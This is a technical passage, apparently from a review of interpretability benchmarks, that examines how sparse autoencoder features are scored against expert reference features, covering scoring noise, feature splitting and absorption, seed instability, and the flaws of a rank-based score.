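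Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scorer was at fault. The experts had tried to describe all of a feature's activations, including the weak ones, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest. The resulting explanations contained qualifications that, in their view, confused the scoring model. They give three examples:

- **Feature 1.** Delphi's explanation was simply the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5%. The expert's also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%.
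- **Feature 7.** The expert described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. This held up in manual testing but scored 30.5%, which is worse than guessing.
- **Feature 11.** The expert found that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input.

The first example is the most convincing. Any sentence containing "so far" fits both explanations, so a competent reader of the expert's explanation should have caught nearly everything that was caught with Delphi's. The second is weaker, because a wrong explanation would also score below chance, and the paper gives no figures for the manual tests. The experts did almost as well as Delphi on a third score, based on text embeddings (85.9% against 87.5%), which suggests that the size of the gap depends on the scoring method. The paper also doesn't discuss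 a possible bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote Delphi's explanations and graded everyone's, so explanations in its own style may have been easier for it to apply.

They also suggest that the features may be too messy for anyone to explain well. That might limit all the methods, but it can't account for the experts' low scores, since Delphi explained the same 27 features.

In this experiment, the experts started from a feature and wrote a description, whereas the curator of a reference set starts from a concept and looks for a feature. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that curators choose badly, but it does show how hard it can be to interpret a disagreement between experts and an automatic score. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 19 of 50 Delphi explanations to be failures by their own criteria, even though Delphi scores well on average.

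### Repeating the scoring

An automatic score can also change when nothing about the feature has changed. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much. They scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied four parts of the process: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the explanation, and the explanation's wording. To summarise the results they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

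$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much features differ from one another, and the second measures how much one feature's score changes between repetitions. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation reflects lasting differences between features. An ICC below 0.5 counts as poor. The table gives the results for detection, the most stable of the four scores tested.

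| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.151 | 0.414 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.178 | 0.071 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.747 | 0.846 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.824 | 0.926 |

The low values in the first row should be interpreted carefully, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But a new random draw from the same collection is an arbitrary change, and it changed the ranking of the features almost completely. For three of the four scores, the top ten features from two draws overlapped about as much as two random lists would. With 250 features, two random top tens share 0.4 features on average.

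These choices mattered more than the SAE design. For one score on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

Averages were much steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. The 27-point gap between the experts and Delphi is far larger than that range, so chance probably didn't cause it, although chance could easily explain a result for a single feature. The experiments can't show whether the scoring model was at fault, because van der Ben and colleagues used the same one throughout. They also tested only one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition.

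They recommend repeating an evaluation with several random draws before trusting it. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) should be at least 0.5, and the lists of top features should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They found that comparing the explanations is no substitute, since these stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

SAEScientist-Bench measures selectivity directly from activations, without written explanations, so most of these sources of variation don't apply to it, but the choice of texts still does. A curator could adapt the check by having several people each write a full set of texts for a concept, then counting how often the same feature ranks first.

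### Tuning only one side

The benchmark also sets the steering scale differently for the two groups of features. Each Expert feature keeps a single scale fixed in advance, while Tan and colleagues calibrate the scale for any other feature that an agent submits.

The agents' features are tried at several scales, including the Expert's own, while each Expert feature is tried at only one, even if that scale was badly chosen. This mostly helps the agents. The Expert features still average 57.75 for steering, against 31.47 for the best agent, so the extra tuning can't explain their lead and may make it look smaller than it is.

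Two details, by contrast, favor the Expert features. The agents' features must pass an automatic check for degeneration during calibration, but the Expert features don't have to. Since the Steering score ignores degeneration, an Expert feature can earn points at a scale too strong for an agent's feature to pass the check. The range of scales also depends on what works for the Expert features, so calibration never tries twice the Expert's scale, even if an agent's feature would work best there.

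The difference in tuning can make results on individual tasks hard to interpret. The rival real estate feature described earlier may steer better because it is the better feature or because the Expert's scale is wrong. Running the same calibration on both features would separate these explanations. Publishing the results at every scale would be better still, because it would show whether one feature steers better at all of them or only at the chosen one.

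### Repeating the curation on a random dictionary

All the checks so far assume that passing the activation and steering tests means something. To test that assumption with a negative control, researchers repeat the whole curation on a dictionary that has learned much less and count how many convincing "expert" features they find.

Korznikov and colleagues propose three such dictionaries, the partly random SAEs mentioned earlier. In the first, the directions are random and never change. In the second, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In the third, the encoder weights, which determine which texts activate each feature, are random. The table compares these with a fully trained SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

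| SAE | Accuracy of the best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random directions | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The accuracy column reports a test that is close to what a curator does. For each concept, the test picks the feature whose mean activation differs most between positive and negative texts, then checks how well that feature alone classifies texts. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

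In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare random dictionaries with trained SAEs, reporting 0.69 against 0.72 for accuracy and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Their table shows that the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different random dictionaries. The dictionary with fixed random directions nearly matches the trained SAE for accuracy but does much worse at editing. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly more accurate in 21 of 30 comparisons. So training helps, but less than one would expect if an SAE had to learn the right features to score well.

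Their explanation is that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance. If activations were in random order, as in the earlier calculation, two rounds of texts should rule out nearly all such matches. But even a random combination of the numbers in the model's state carries some information about language or topic. The experiment is needed to measure how often that is enough to pass, because no simple formula gives the answer.

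Random encoder weights are the best control for the activation test, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. Random directions are better for the steering test, because a trained encoder can learn to fire on Portuguese even when the feature's direction is meaningless. Tan and colleagues steer with a random direction, but they don't select it from a set of candidates. A stricter control would search an entire random dictionary for the best candidate and steer with that.

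The test would require moderate resources. Each SAE in the table took about 12 hours to train on one high-end chip, and the curators could work without knowing which dictionary was real. If the random dictionary produced perfect selectivity for most concepts, the Expert average of 98.92 would mean very little. That seems unlikely, because the best random features in the table are far from perfect classifiers, but Tan and colleagues do not report running the test.

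### Judging a search by its own results

A reference set can also favour discovery methods that resemble the one its curators used. Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this problem for decades. They can't read millions of documents for every query, so they use pooling, in which people judge only the top results from several search systems and every other document counts as irrelevant. A new system then gets no credit for good documents it finds outside the pool.

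Slides from CLEF, a European forum for evaluating search systems, call a test collection fair if it isn't biased against the systems that helped build it, and reusable if it also isn't biased against other systems. A reference set has to be reusable, since it is meant to judge methods that its curators never tried.

Pools can be systematically biased. In *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) found that pools too small for the number of documents favour relevant documents containing words from the topic's title. A curator who looks only at the strongest activations could similarly favour features that respond to the most obvious words. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz and Mitra (2020) simulated pools built only from traditional search systems, which mainly match words. These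 pools could give biased results for neural systems, which may find different kinds of relevant documents.

The bias isn't inevitable. Voorhees and colleagues tested a collection from 1999 with three modern neural systems. Assessors judged 3,842 documents from outside the original pool and found only 158 relevant. Adding these judgements barely changed the ranking of 134 sets of search results. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.993, so about 30 of the 8,911 pairs changed order. But the original pool was unusually thorough, with 86,830 judged documents. It included the top 100 results from each of 71 sets, some of which came from people searching by hand. A reference set with one feature per concept covers far fewer of the possible answers.

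Researchers can test for the bias by leaving one contributor out. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, did this with 11 search systems in six families. They removed the documents that only one family had found, counted them as irrelevant, and ranked the systems again. Eight pairs of systems swapped places on one dataset, ten on another, one on a third and none on the fourth. Their remedy is to judge whatever a new system returns, which a language model can do cheaply. This removed all 19 swaps, although it relies on the language model's judgements being right.

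Curators could run the same test on a reference set by collecting candidates through several routes, such as contrasting texts, label searches, output scores and similarity to a supervised direction, and then checking which reference features change when they leave one route out. A narrow search can miss a strong candidate. For Portuguese, none of Sol's first lists of strong features included feature 49607, which has perfect selectivity on the benchmark's texts and steers slightly better than the Expert feature.

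SAEScientist-Bench already applies part of Nelson and colleagues' remedy. It measures the selectivity and steering of whatever feature an agent submits, so a feature can score well on these measures without matching the Expert. The benchmark's third score is more exposed to pooling bias, because it compares the submitted feature's rank in the dictionary with the Expert's, by activation on the positive texts. If the curators favoured strong activations when they chose the Expert, agents that search the same way will tend to score higher. Feature 49607 gets 3.97 on this third score, while the Expert gets 100 by definition.

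## Handling concepts that several features fit

Three features in the layer-9 dictionary make Gemma write Portuguese about equally well. The Expert feature, 41424, has a Steering score of 85.00, while 49607 has 88.75 and 27283 has 84.38. A reference set that accepts only 41424 counts the other two as misses. Some mismatches are real mistakes, but others can arise because SAE training tends to spread one concept over several features. How it does so varies with the dictionary size and the random initialization.

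### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023, several narrower features each cover part of a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites one of their examples, in which a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, became three features in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

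In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of its own examples because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *A is for Absorption* after studying the first letters of words, which anyone can check. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, then looked for the SAE feature closest to the classifier's direction.

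In one dictionary for the model's first layer, the letter L is split between two features. Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues classified words with the best single feature, then with the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because the parts are easy to find and describe.

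Absorption is much harder to notice. At layer 3, feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on the word "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as 6510's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the state. Switching off 1085 affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of 1085's direction before switching it off.

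The penalty on active features explains why this happens. Suppose *s* and *w* are perpendicular directions of length 1, for "starts with S" and "short". The state for "short" contains both, and an SAE can rebuild their sum in two ways:

$$s + w \;=\; 1\cdot s + 1\cdot w \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{s+w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first way uses two features with a total activation of 2, and the second uses one merged feature with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the state exactly, so a penalty on either the number of active features or their total activation favours the merged one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial states with four planted features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only together with another, the SAE learned a merged feature for the pair, and the general feature stopped firing on states that contained both.

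"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The Gemma Scope dictionaries it tested had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The benchmark's dictionaries have 131,072, so absorption may be at least as common in them, but they belong to a larger model, so the experiments can't confirm this.

A "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short" can still get a perfect score, because an expert who tests it on eight words will probably not include that one. The best protection is to write many more positive texts after choosing a feature, look for any where it does not activate, and list the features that activate most strongly on those texts.

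### Why no dictionary has the final list

Leask and colleagues call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If a new feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it supplies information that was missing. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, and the same information is now included twice.

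Some features in a larger dictionary capture information that a smaller one lacks. A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest features in a 768-feature dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. In total, 657 features in the larger dictionary have no close counterpart in the smaller one. An expert using the smaller dictionary would not find a suitable feature for "make sure".

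To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. The simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation in the originals, so the decomposition is partial. But when GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of the parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

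Larger dictionaries can therefore be worse for a simple concept. Leask and colleagues imagine a small dictionary with three colour features and three shape features, and a larger one with a feature for each of the nine combinations. The larger dictionary represents a blue square with one active feature instead of two. But an expert who searches it for "blue" finds separate features for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, none of which covers all blue shapes alone. They conclude that no single dictionary size suits every purpose and recommend trying several. Their experiments cover two fairly small models.

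### Training again with a different seed

Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 30% of their features for a dictionary of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller dictionary in Pythia 160M.

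Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for predicting when it fired. The feature's nearest match in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10.

A similarity score needs a baseline because the best match among thousands of random directions scores well above zero. Two ICML 2026 papers provide one by comparing trained dictionaries with random ones. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small arithmetic model. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level, which implies a score of about 0.30 for random dictionaries. With enough training, agreement on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times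 the random level.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that after short training runs, reconstruction can look finished while the decoder directions from different seeds agree no better than random ones, to within 1.5%. Longer training brings the directions closer together, but agreement in when features fire and what they do takes longer to improve.

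So some of the disagreement comes from stopping too early. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by choosing the SAE design and training carefully. They matched directions from separate runs one to one and got an average similarity of about 0.80. This is consistent with the 30% figure, because many features can fall below the 0.7 threshold even when the average is 0.80.

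Their experiments with planted features also show that two runs can learn different features without either set being wrong. With 80 true features and a dictionary of 160, the learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those from other runs. The dictionary had room for several good matches to each true feature, and different runs learned different ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds to see which features reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features fired less often and responded more to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.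 Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the model's state. Two runs can divide this region differently, so if a reference feature is missing from a new dictionary, a combination of features in that dictionary may still express the same concept.

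Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, so the collection can't show whether feature 41424, or anything like it, would appear in another run. If the GPT-2 result carries over to Gemma, features for broad concepts such as Portuguese or weather forecasts may be more likely to reappear than features for spelling patterns. Researchers would have to train a second dictionary with a different seed and repeat the curation to find out.

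The seed can affect causal tests too. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries for a model of astronomical images. Changing only the seed moved the result of a causal test by up to 18.4 percentage points, although all 15 dictionaries did better than a random direction.

### Tax filing: a reference that misses part of its concept

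While searching for a tax filing feature at layer 9, Claude Opus 5 compared the reference feature, 18713, with a rival, 64827:

| Text | 18713 (Expert) | 64827 |
|---|---|---|
| Income below the filing threshold | 9.12 | 58.00 |
| Deductions on Schedule A | 32.83 | 46.92 |
| Form 4868, for extra time to file | 0.90 | 46.75 |
| A local property tax rate (control) | 0.00 | 1.12 |

Tan and colleagues describe 64827 as a feature for specialised filing forms and 18713 as the broader tax concept, but the activations suggest the reverse. Feature 64827 responds strongly to all three filing texts, most of all to the one about the income threshold, while 18713 responds strongly only to Schedule A. Feature 64827 is the second strongest in the dictionary on the text about Form 4868, where 18713 ranks 17,690th.

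The text about Form 4868 should count as a positive text because the benchmark's criteria for tax filing accept filing instructions that involve "returns, taxable income, credits, deductions, or forms". AUROC would not reveal the gap, because both features activate more on all three filing texts than on the control. The reference feature's lowest activation on a filing text is 0.90, compared with 0.00 on the control. A single control with an activation of 1 would rank above that filing text and lower the reference feature's AUROC.

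Splitting could explain the gap if one feature covers filing procedures in general and the other mainly covers deductions. Absorption by 64827 is less likely, because both features fire on Schedule A, so 64827 doesn't always replace the reference. Another feature could still have absorbed the reference, because at least one fired more strongly than 64827 on the Form 4868 text. Researchers could test this as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", by switching off the strongest features one at a time and measuring how the model's predictions about the form change.

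The curators may also have missed a better feature. Four texts can't settle this, particularly since they include only one control and don't test steering. But on this evidence, a benchmark shouldn't treat feature 64827 as a wrong answer.

### Real estate: two rivals that steer more strongly

For real estate listings, Tan and colleagues compare nine searches, three each by GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. None of the searches returned the reference feature. The steering effect in the table is the Steering score divided by 100.

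| Feature | Searches that chose it | AUROC | Steering effect | Degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27182 (Expert) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.394 | Not reported |
| 17219 | 7 | 0.917 | 0.900 | 32.5% |
| 84434 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 52.5% |

Sol and Grok rejected feature 84434 because it also responded to advertisements unrelated to housing. Kimi K3 accepted this leakage because the feature covered more kinds of listing. The leakage doesn't show up on the benchmark's own texts, which 84434 separates perfectly, while 17219 gets 8 of the 96 pairs wrong. Each verdict may be right for the texts it was based on.

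Without a degeneration rate for the reference, one might suspect that the rivals only win by producing broken text about houses. The published figures are enough to rule this out. If every degenerate answer from 84434 had the highest possible relevance, those answers would supply 0.525 of its effect. The usable answers must then supply at least

$$0.944 - 0.525 = 0.419$$

For 17219, the minimum is 0.900 − 0.325 = 0.575. Assuming the control answers again had a relevance of zero, the reference reaches only 0.394 in total, even if none of its answers are degenerate. Both rivals therefore produced more usable real estate content at the scales tested.

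"Usable" is a low standard here, since answers steered with either rival averaged only 1.1 out of 4 for following the original instruction. The reference might also do better at another scale. Still, choosing either rival isn't a mistake if the aim is to make the model write listings. Someone who wants to detect listings could reasonably prefer the reference, and a reference set could name one feature for each purpose.

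### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept several features for a concept | Equally good alternatives | The list may be incomplete and applies to only one dictionary |
| Narrow the concept | Splits that people can put into words | Curators may fit the wording to the feature |
| Give credit for behaviour, whatever the feature's number | Good features that nobody listed | Depends on the test texts and the judge |
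| Score a small group of features together | Concepts spread over several features | A larger group can fit by luck |

Tan and colleagues suggest using multiple reference features in future work. The simplest version is a list of accepted features that have all passed the same tests on new texts. For Portuguese, the list could start with features 41424, 49607 and 27283. Curators would need to set the acceptance standard before they see any agent's answer, or they could add whatever a favoured method returns.

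Narrowing the concept works well for the letter L, because "starts with a lowercase l" and "starts with a capital L" are both clear concepts. Curators could similarly divide tax filing into calculating taxable income and completing forms. But narrowing wouldn't help with absorption, because nobody would think of "words that start with S, except short" as a concept. The narrower wording might also suit one dictionary but not another, which would make the reference set less useful for comparing them.

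Testing behaviour avoids both problems, since it doesn't matter which number a feature has or how the dictionary divides the concept. The benchmark's selectivity and steering scores already work this way. But a feature can score well on 20 texts for the wrong reason, like the one that responded to doctors' notes instead of symptoms. The partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues also scored fairly well on such tests, so curators should set the pass mark above the best result from a random dictionary.

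When a concept is split across several features, the natural reference is a group of them, so curators first need to find candidates. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) looks for near-duplicates by grouping features whose directions are all similar to one another, and repeats this at similarity thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 because a single threshold can be misleading. This method would miss the parts of a split concept if their directions differ a lot, so curators should also look for features that fire on positive texts the reference misses.

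A simple way to score a group is to take its strongest activation on each text. The two L features then cover both kinds of token. For tax filing, the pair 18713 and 64827 would have activations of 58.00, 46.92 and 46.75 on the three filing texts and 1.12 on the control. These are the same as for 64827 alone, so the reference, 18713, adds nothing to the group on these texts. Curators can follow Chanin and colleagues' rule for splits and keep an extra feature only if it clearly improves classification, preferably on texts they didn't use to build the group.

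There is less evidence for steering with groups of features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested sets of 100 to 1,500 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, in tasks such as changing a text's sentiment or making it less toxic. Success rose quickly as they added features, then levelled off or fell. In another test, they kept the 50 features with the highest statistical scores and drew 50 more at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100 features, so a feature's score is an imperfect guide to its value in a group.

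They then replaced some of the high-scoring features with close neighbours of the others, weighting each neighbour by its similarity. Average success rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, but by only 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. This supports the idea that split features share a steering effect. It is weak evidence for groups of two or three features, because the sets were much larger and the tasks dealt more with style and behaviour than with a single concept. Louapre's test with eight Eiffel Tower features, which also brought only a slight improvement, is closer to what a reference set would need.

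The most practical combination is a short list of accepted features, with behaviour tests for any feature that isn't on it. Groups are worth the extra work when no single feature covers the positive texts.

### Telling a mistake from a second valid answer

When a method returns a feature that isn't on the list, curators can test it and the reference on the same independently written texts. The result depends on where the two features differ:

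- **The new feature fails on the controls.** This is a mistake, like choosing feature 19127 for cats.
- **The new feature covers only part of the concept.** It could belong in a group, but it isn't a full answer on its own. Feature 2662 for cats is an example.
- **Both features pass.** The new feature is a second valid answer if it also steers about as well without producing more broken text. Feature 49607 for Portuguese comes close, and its weak activations matter only if the task asks for a prominent feature.
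- **The reference fails where the new feature passes.** The reference is then at fault, or the concept's wording is too broad for it. Feature 64827 for tax filing may be such a case.

If the reference is wrong, curators should correct it and rescore every method, including those that matched the old version. Otherwise, a method with the same error as the experts' reference would keep the credit it got for matching.

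## Scoring a discovered feature against the reference

Researchers can score a submitted feature in six ways. Four measure its agreement with the reference, so any error in the reference affects those scores. The other two, selectivity and steering effect, test the feature itself.

| Measure | Depends on the reference? | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature number | Yes | The method found the expert's feature | A mistake or a second valid answer |
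| Correlation of activations | Yes | Both features respond to the same texts, including any wrong ones | They respond to different texts, and either could be right |
| Cosine between directions | Yes | Adding either direction changes the model's state in nearly the same way | The directions differ, though both may still produce the concept |
| Relative rank | Yes | The feature is more prominent than the reference on positive texts | It is weaker, or silent on at least one positive text |
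| Selectivity | No | It activates more on positive texts than on controls | It doesn't separate them |
| Steering effect | Only through the range of scales tried | It makes the model write about, or in, the concept | It does no more than the control conditions |

Tan and colleagues build their overall score from relative rank, selectivity and steering effect. They report identity matches separately.

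### Same number, same activations, same direction

An identity match means the method returned the same feature number as the reference. A random guess would match once in 131,072 tries, so a match is strong evidence that the method and the expert reached the same answer. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that they disagree, because several features can fit a concept.

Features also can't be matched by identity across dictionaries, so researchers look for the most similar direction instead. They can pair the two dictionaries' features one to one or take the nearest direction for each. Paulo and Belrose found that both methods gave nearly the same average similarity, so the nearest direction is usually enough for a single reference feature.

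Correlation measures whether two features' activations rise and fall together. The activations of the reference feature, 41424, and those of feature 49607 have a correlation of 0.76 over the benchmark's 20 texts for Portuguese, but −0.12 over the eight Portuguese sentences alone. The first correlation is high because both features activate more on Portuguese than on the controls, but they activate strongly on different Portuguese sentences. The reference's highest activation, 25.4, is on a sentence about reviewing results before making a decision, where 49607's activation is only 2.6.

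A feature can also correlate highly with the reference because it shares the reference's errors. The reference reaches 13.0 on the English sentence about "uma" and "não", while feature 49607 correctly does not activate. Excluding that sentence would raise 49607's correlation with the reference from 0.76 to 0.79. Feature 27283 does activate on the sentence, and its correlation is 0.92 even though it is less selective than 49607. For real estate listings, the two rival features that steered more than twice as strongly as the reference had correlations of only 0.427 and 0.343 with it.

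The cosine compares the directions that the features add to the model's state. Lieberum and colleagues kept every direction in Gemma Scope at length 1 during training, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the cosine is close to 1, steering with either feature at the same scale should have nearly the same effect. But Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that the cosine doesn't test whether the features are active on the same tokens.

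In practice, cosine similarity and activation similarity are often correlated. When Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, cosine similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity among feature pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

However, in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found exceptions after training SAEs on a small artificial model with known features. Even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features with a cosine of at least 0.90 to a known direction never fired when the known feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 never did.

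Some failures occurred because the model stored two features as opposite directions, *d* and −*d*. Bal's matching ignored the sign, so an SAE feature for *d* also counted as a perfect match for −*d*. The feature's activation can't be negative, so it never fires for −*d*, although a researcher can still steer towards −*d* by subtracting it. A comparison with a reference feature should therefore keep the sign of the cosine.

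Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on a model's output. Li trained SAEs with different seeds on two image models, paired their features by cosine similarity, then removed a feature and, separately, its match. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in output differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In the hardest setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their directions and their encoder weights both had cosine similarities above 0.7.

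The squared difference between what the two features add to the state, relative to the first feature's contribution, shows why:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the similarity of the activations across tokens, and *r* is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. Li's limit for this error is 0.25, the square of one half. With *r* = 1, *c* = 0.95 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.52 = 0.48, so the pair fails even though its directions are nearly identical. Across the three main settings, this calculation wrongly predicted the result of the output test for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs.

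If *r* is below 0.5, the error exceeds 0.25 whatever the other two values are. On the benchmark's texts, feature 49607's activations are about 0.30 times the size of the reference's. Removing 49607 would therefore be a poor substitute for removing the reference, even if their directions were identical. Its weak activations matter much less in steering, because the researcher sets the strength.

### The rank score

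For each positive text, Tan and colleagues sort the whole dictionary by activation. The strongest feature has rank 1, and a silent feature gets the worst possible rank, 131,072. They average each feature's rank over the positive texts and compare the submitted feature's average, $r_f$, with the reference's, $r_{exp}$:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{exp}}{r_f + r_{exp}}$$

The score runs from 0 to 200 and depends only on the ratio of the feature's average rank to the reference's. A feature as prominent as the reference gets 100. One with twice the reference's average rank gets 66.7, and one with nine times that rank gets 20.

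The highest possible score depends on the reference. The Portuguese reference has an average rank of 13, so a feature that ranked first on every text would score 185.7. If the reference always ranked first, no feature could score more than 100.

A reference that misses part of its concept has the opposite effect. On the three filing texts in the tax example, the reference ranked 172nd, 3rd and 17,690th, while its rival 64827 ranked 1st, 2nd and 2nd. The rival would score 199.9 on those texts, mainly because the reference ranked so poorly on the third.

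One silent text is enough to ruin a score. Suppose a feature ranks 13th on seven of the eight Portuguese sentences and doesn't fire on the eighth. Its average rank is

$$\frac{7 \times 13 + 131{,}072}{8} \approx 16{,}395$$

which gives a rank score of about 0.16. Selectivity already penalises this gap, but far less. If the feature otherwise separates the texts perfectly, its selectivity score is between 75 and 87.5, depending on how many controls are also silent.

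The penalty also depends on the number of features in the dictionary. With 16,384 features and the same seven ranks, the rank score would be 1.25, about eight times as high, even though the feature responds to the same texts.

### The Portuguese scores

For feature 49607, the average rank is 642.625, so its rank score is

$$100 \times \frac{2 \times 13}{642.625 + 13} = 3.97$$

The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average of the three components. For feature 49607, this is (3.97 + 100 + 88.75) / 3 = 64.24. The table compares four features, and its last column averages only selectivity and steering.

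| Feature | Average rank | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall | Without rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 (Expert) | 13 | 100 | 100 | 85.00 | 95.00 | 92.5 |
| 49607 | 642.625 | 3.97 | 100 | 88.75 | 64.24 | 94.4 |
| 27283 | about 71 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.38 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| 114418 | about 33,000 | 0.08 | 41.7 | 0 | 13.9 | 20.8 |

Feature 49607 equals the reference on selectivity and slightly exceeds it on steering, but its overall score is almost 31 points lower. It loses 32 points on the rank component and gains just over one from better steering. It also scores lower overall than feature 27283, which is worse at both separating the texts and steering.

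Without rank, feature 49607 moves from third place to first. Its lead over the reference comes from an average relevance of 3.55 out of 4 against 3.40, a difference too small to show that it is the better feature. But the two are close enough that a 31-point gap between them is misleading.

The same formula gives similar scores to some features that should score differently. Feature 114418 doesn't fire on two of the eight Portuguese sentences and scores 0.08, while feature 49607 fires on all eight and scores 3.97. When this score is averaged with two others, each out of 100, that difference changes the average by only 1.3 points.

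### Other ways to use the ranks

Percentiles inflate scores, because any feature that fires at all outranks every silent one. Feature 49607 ranks 643rd in a dictionary of 131,072, so its percentile would be 99.5 and the reference's 99.99, which hides most of the difference between them.

A logarithmic scale is a reasonable compromise. If *N* is the number of features in the dictionary, the score could be

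$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\ln r}{\ln N}\right)$$

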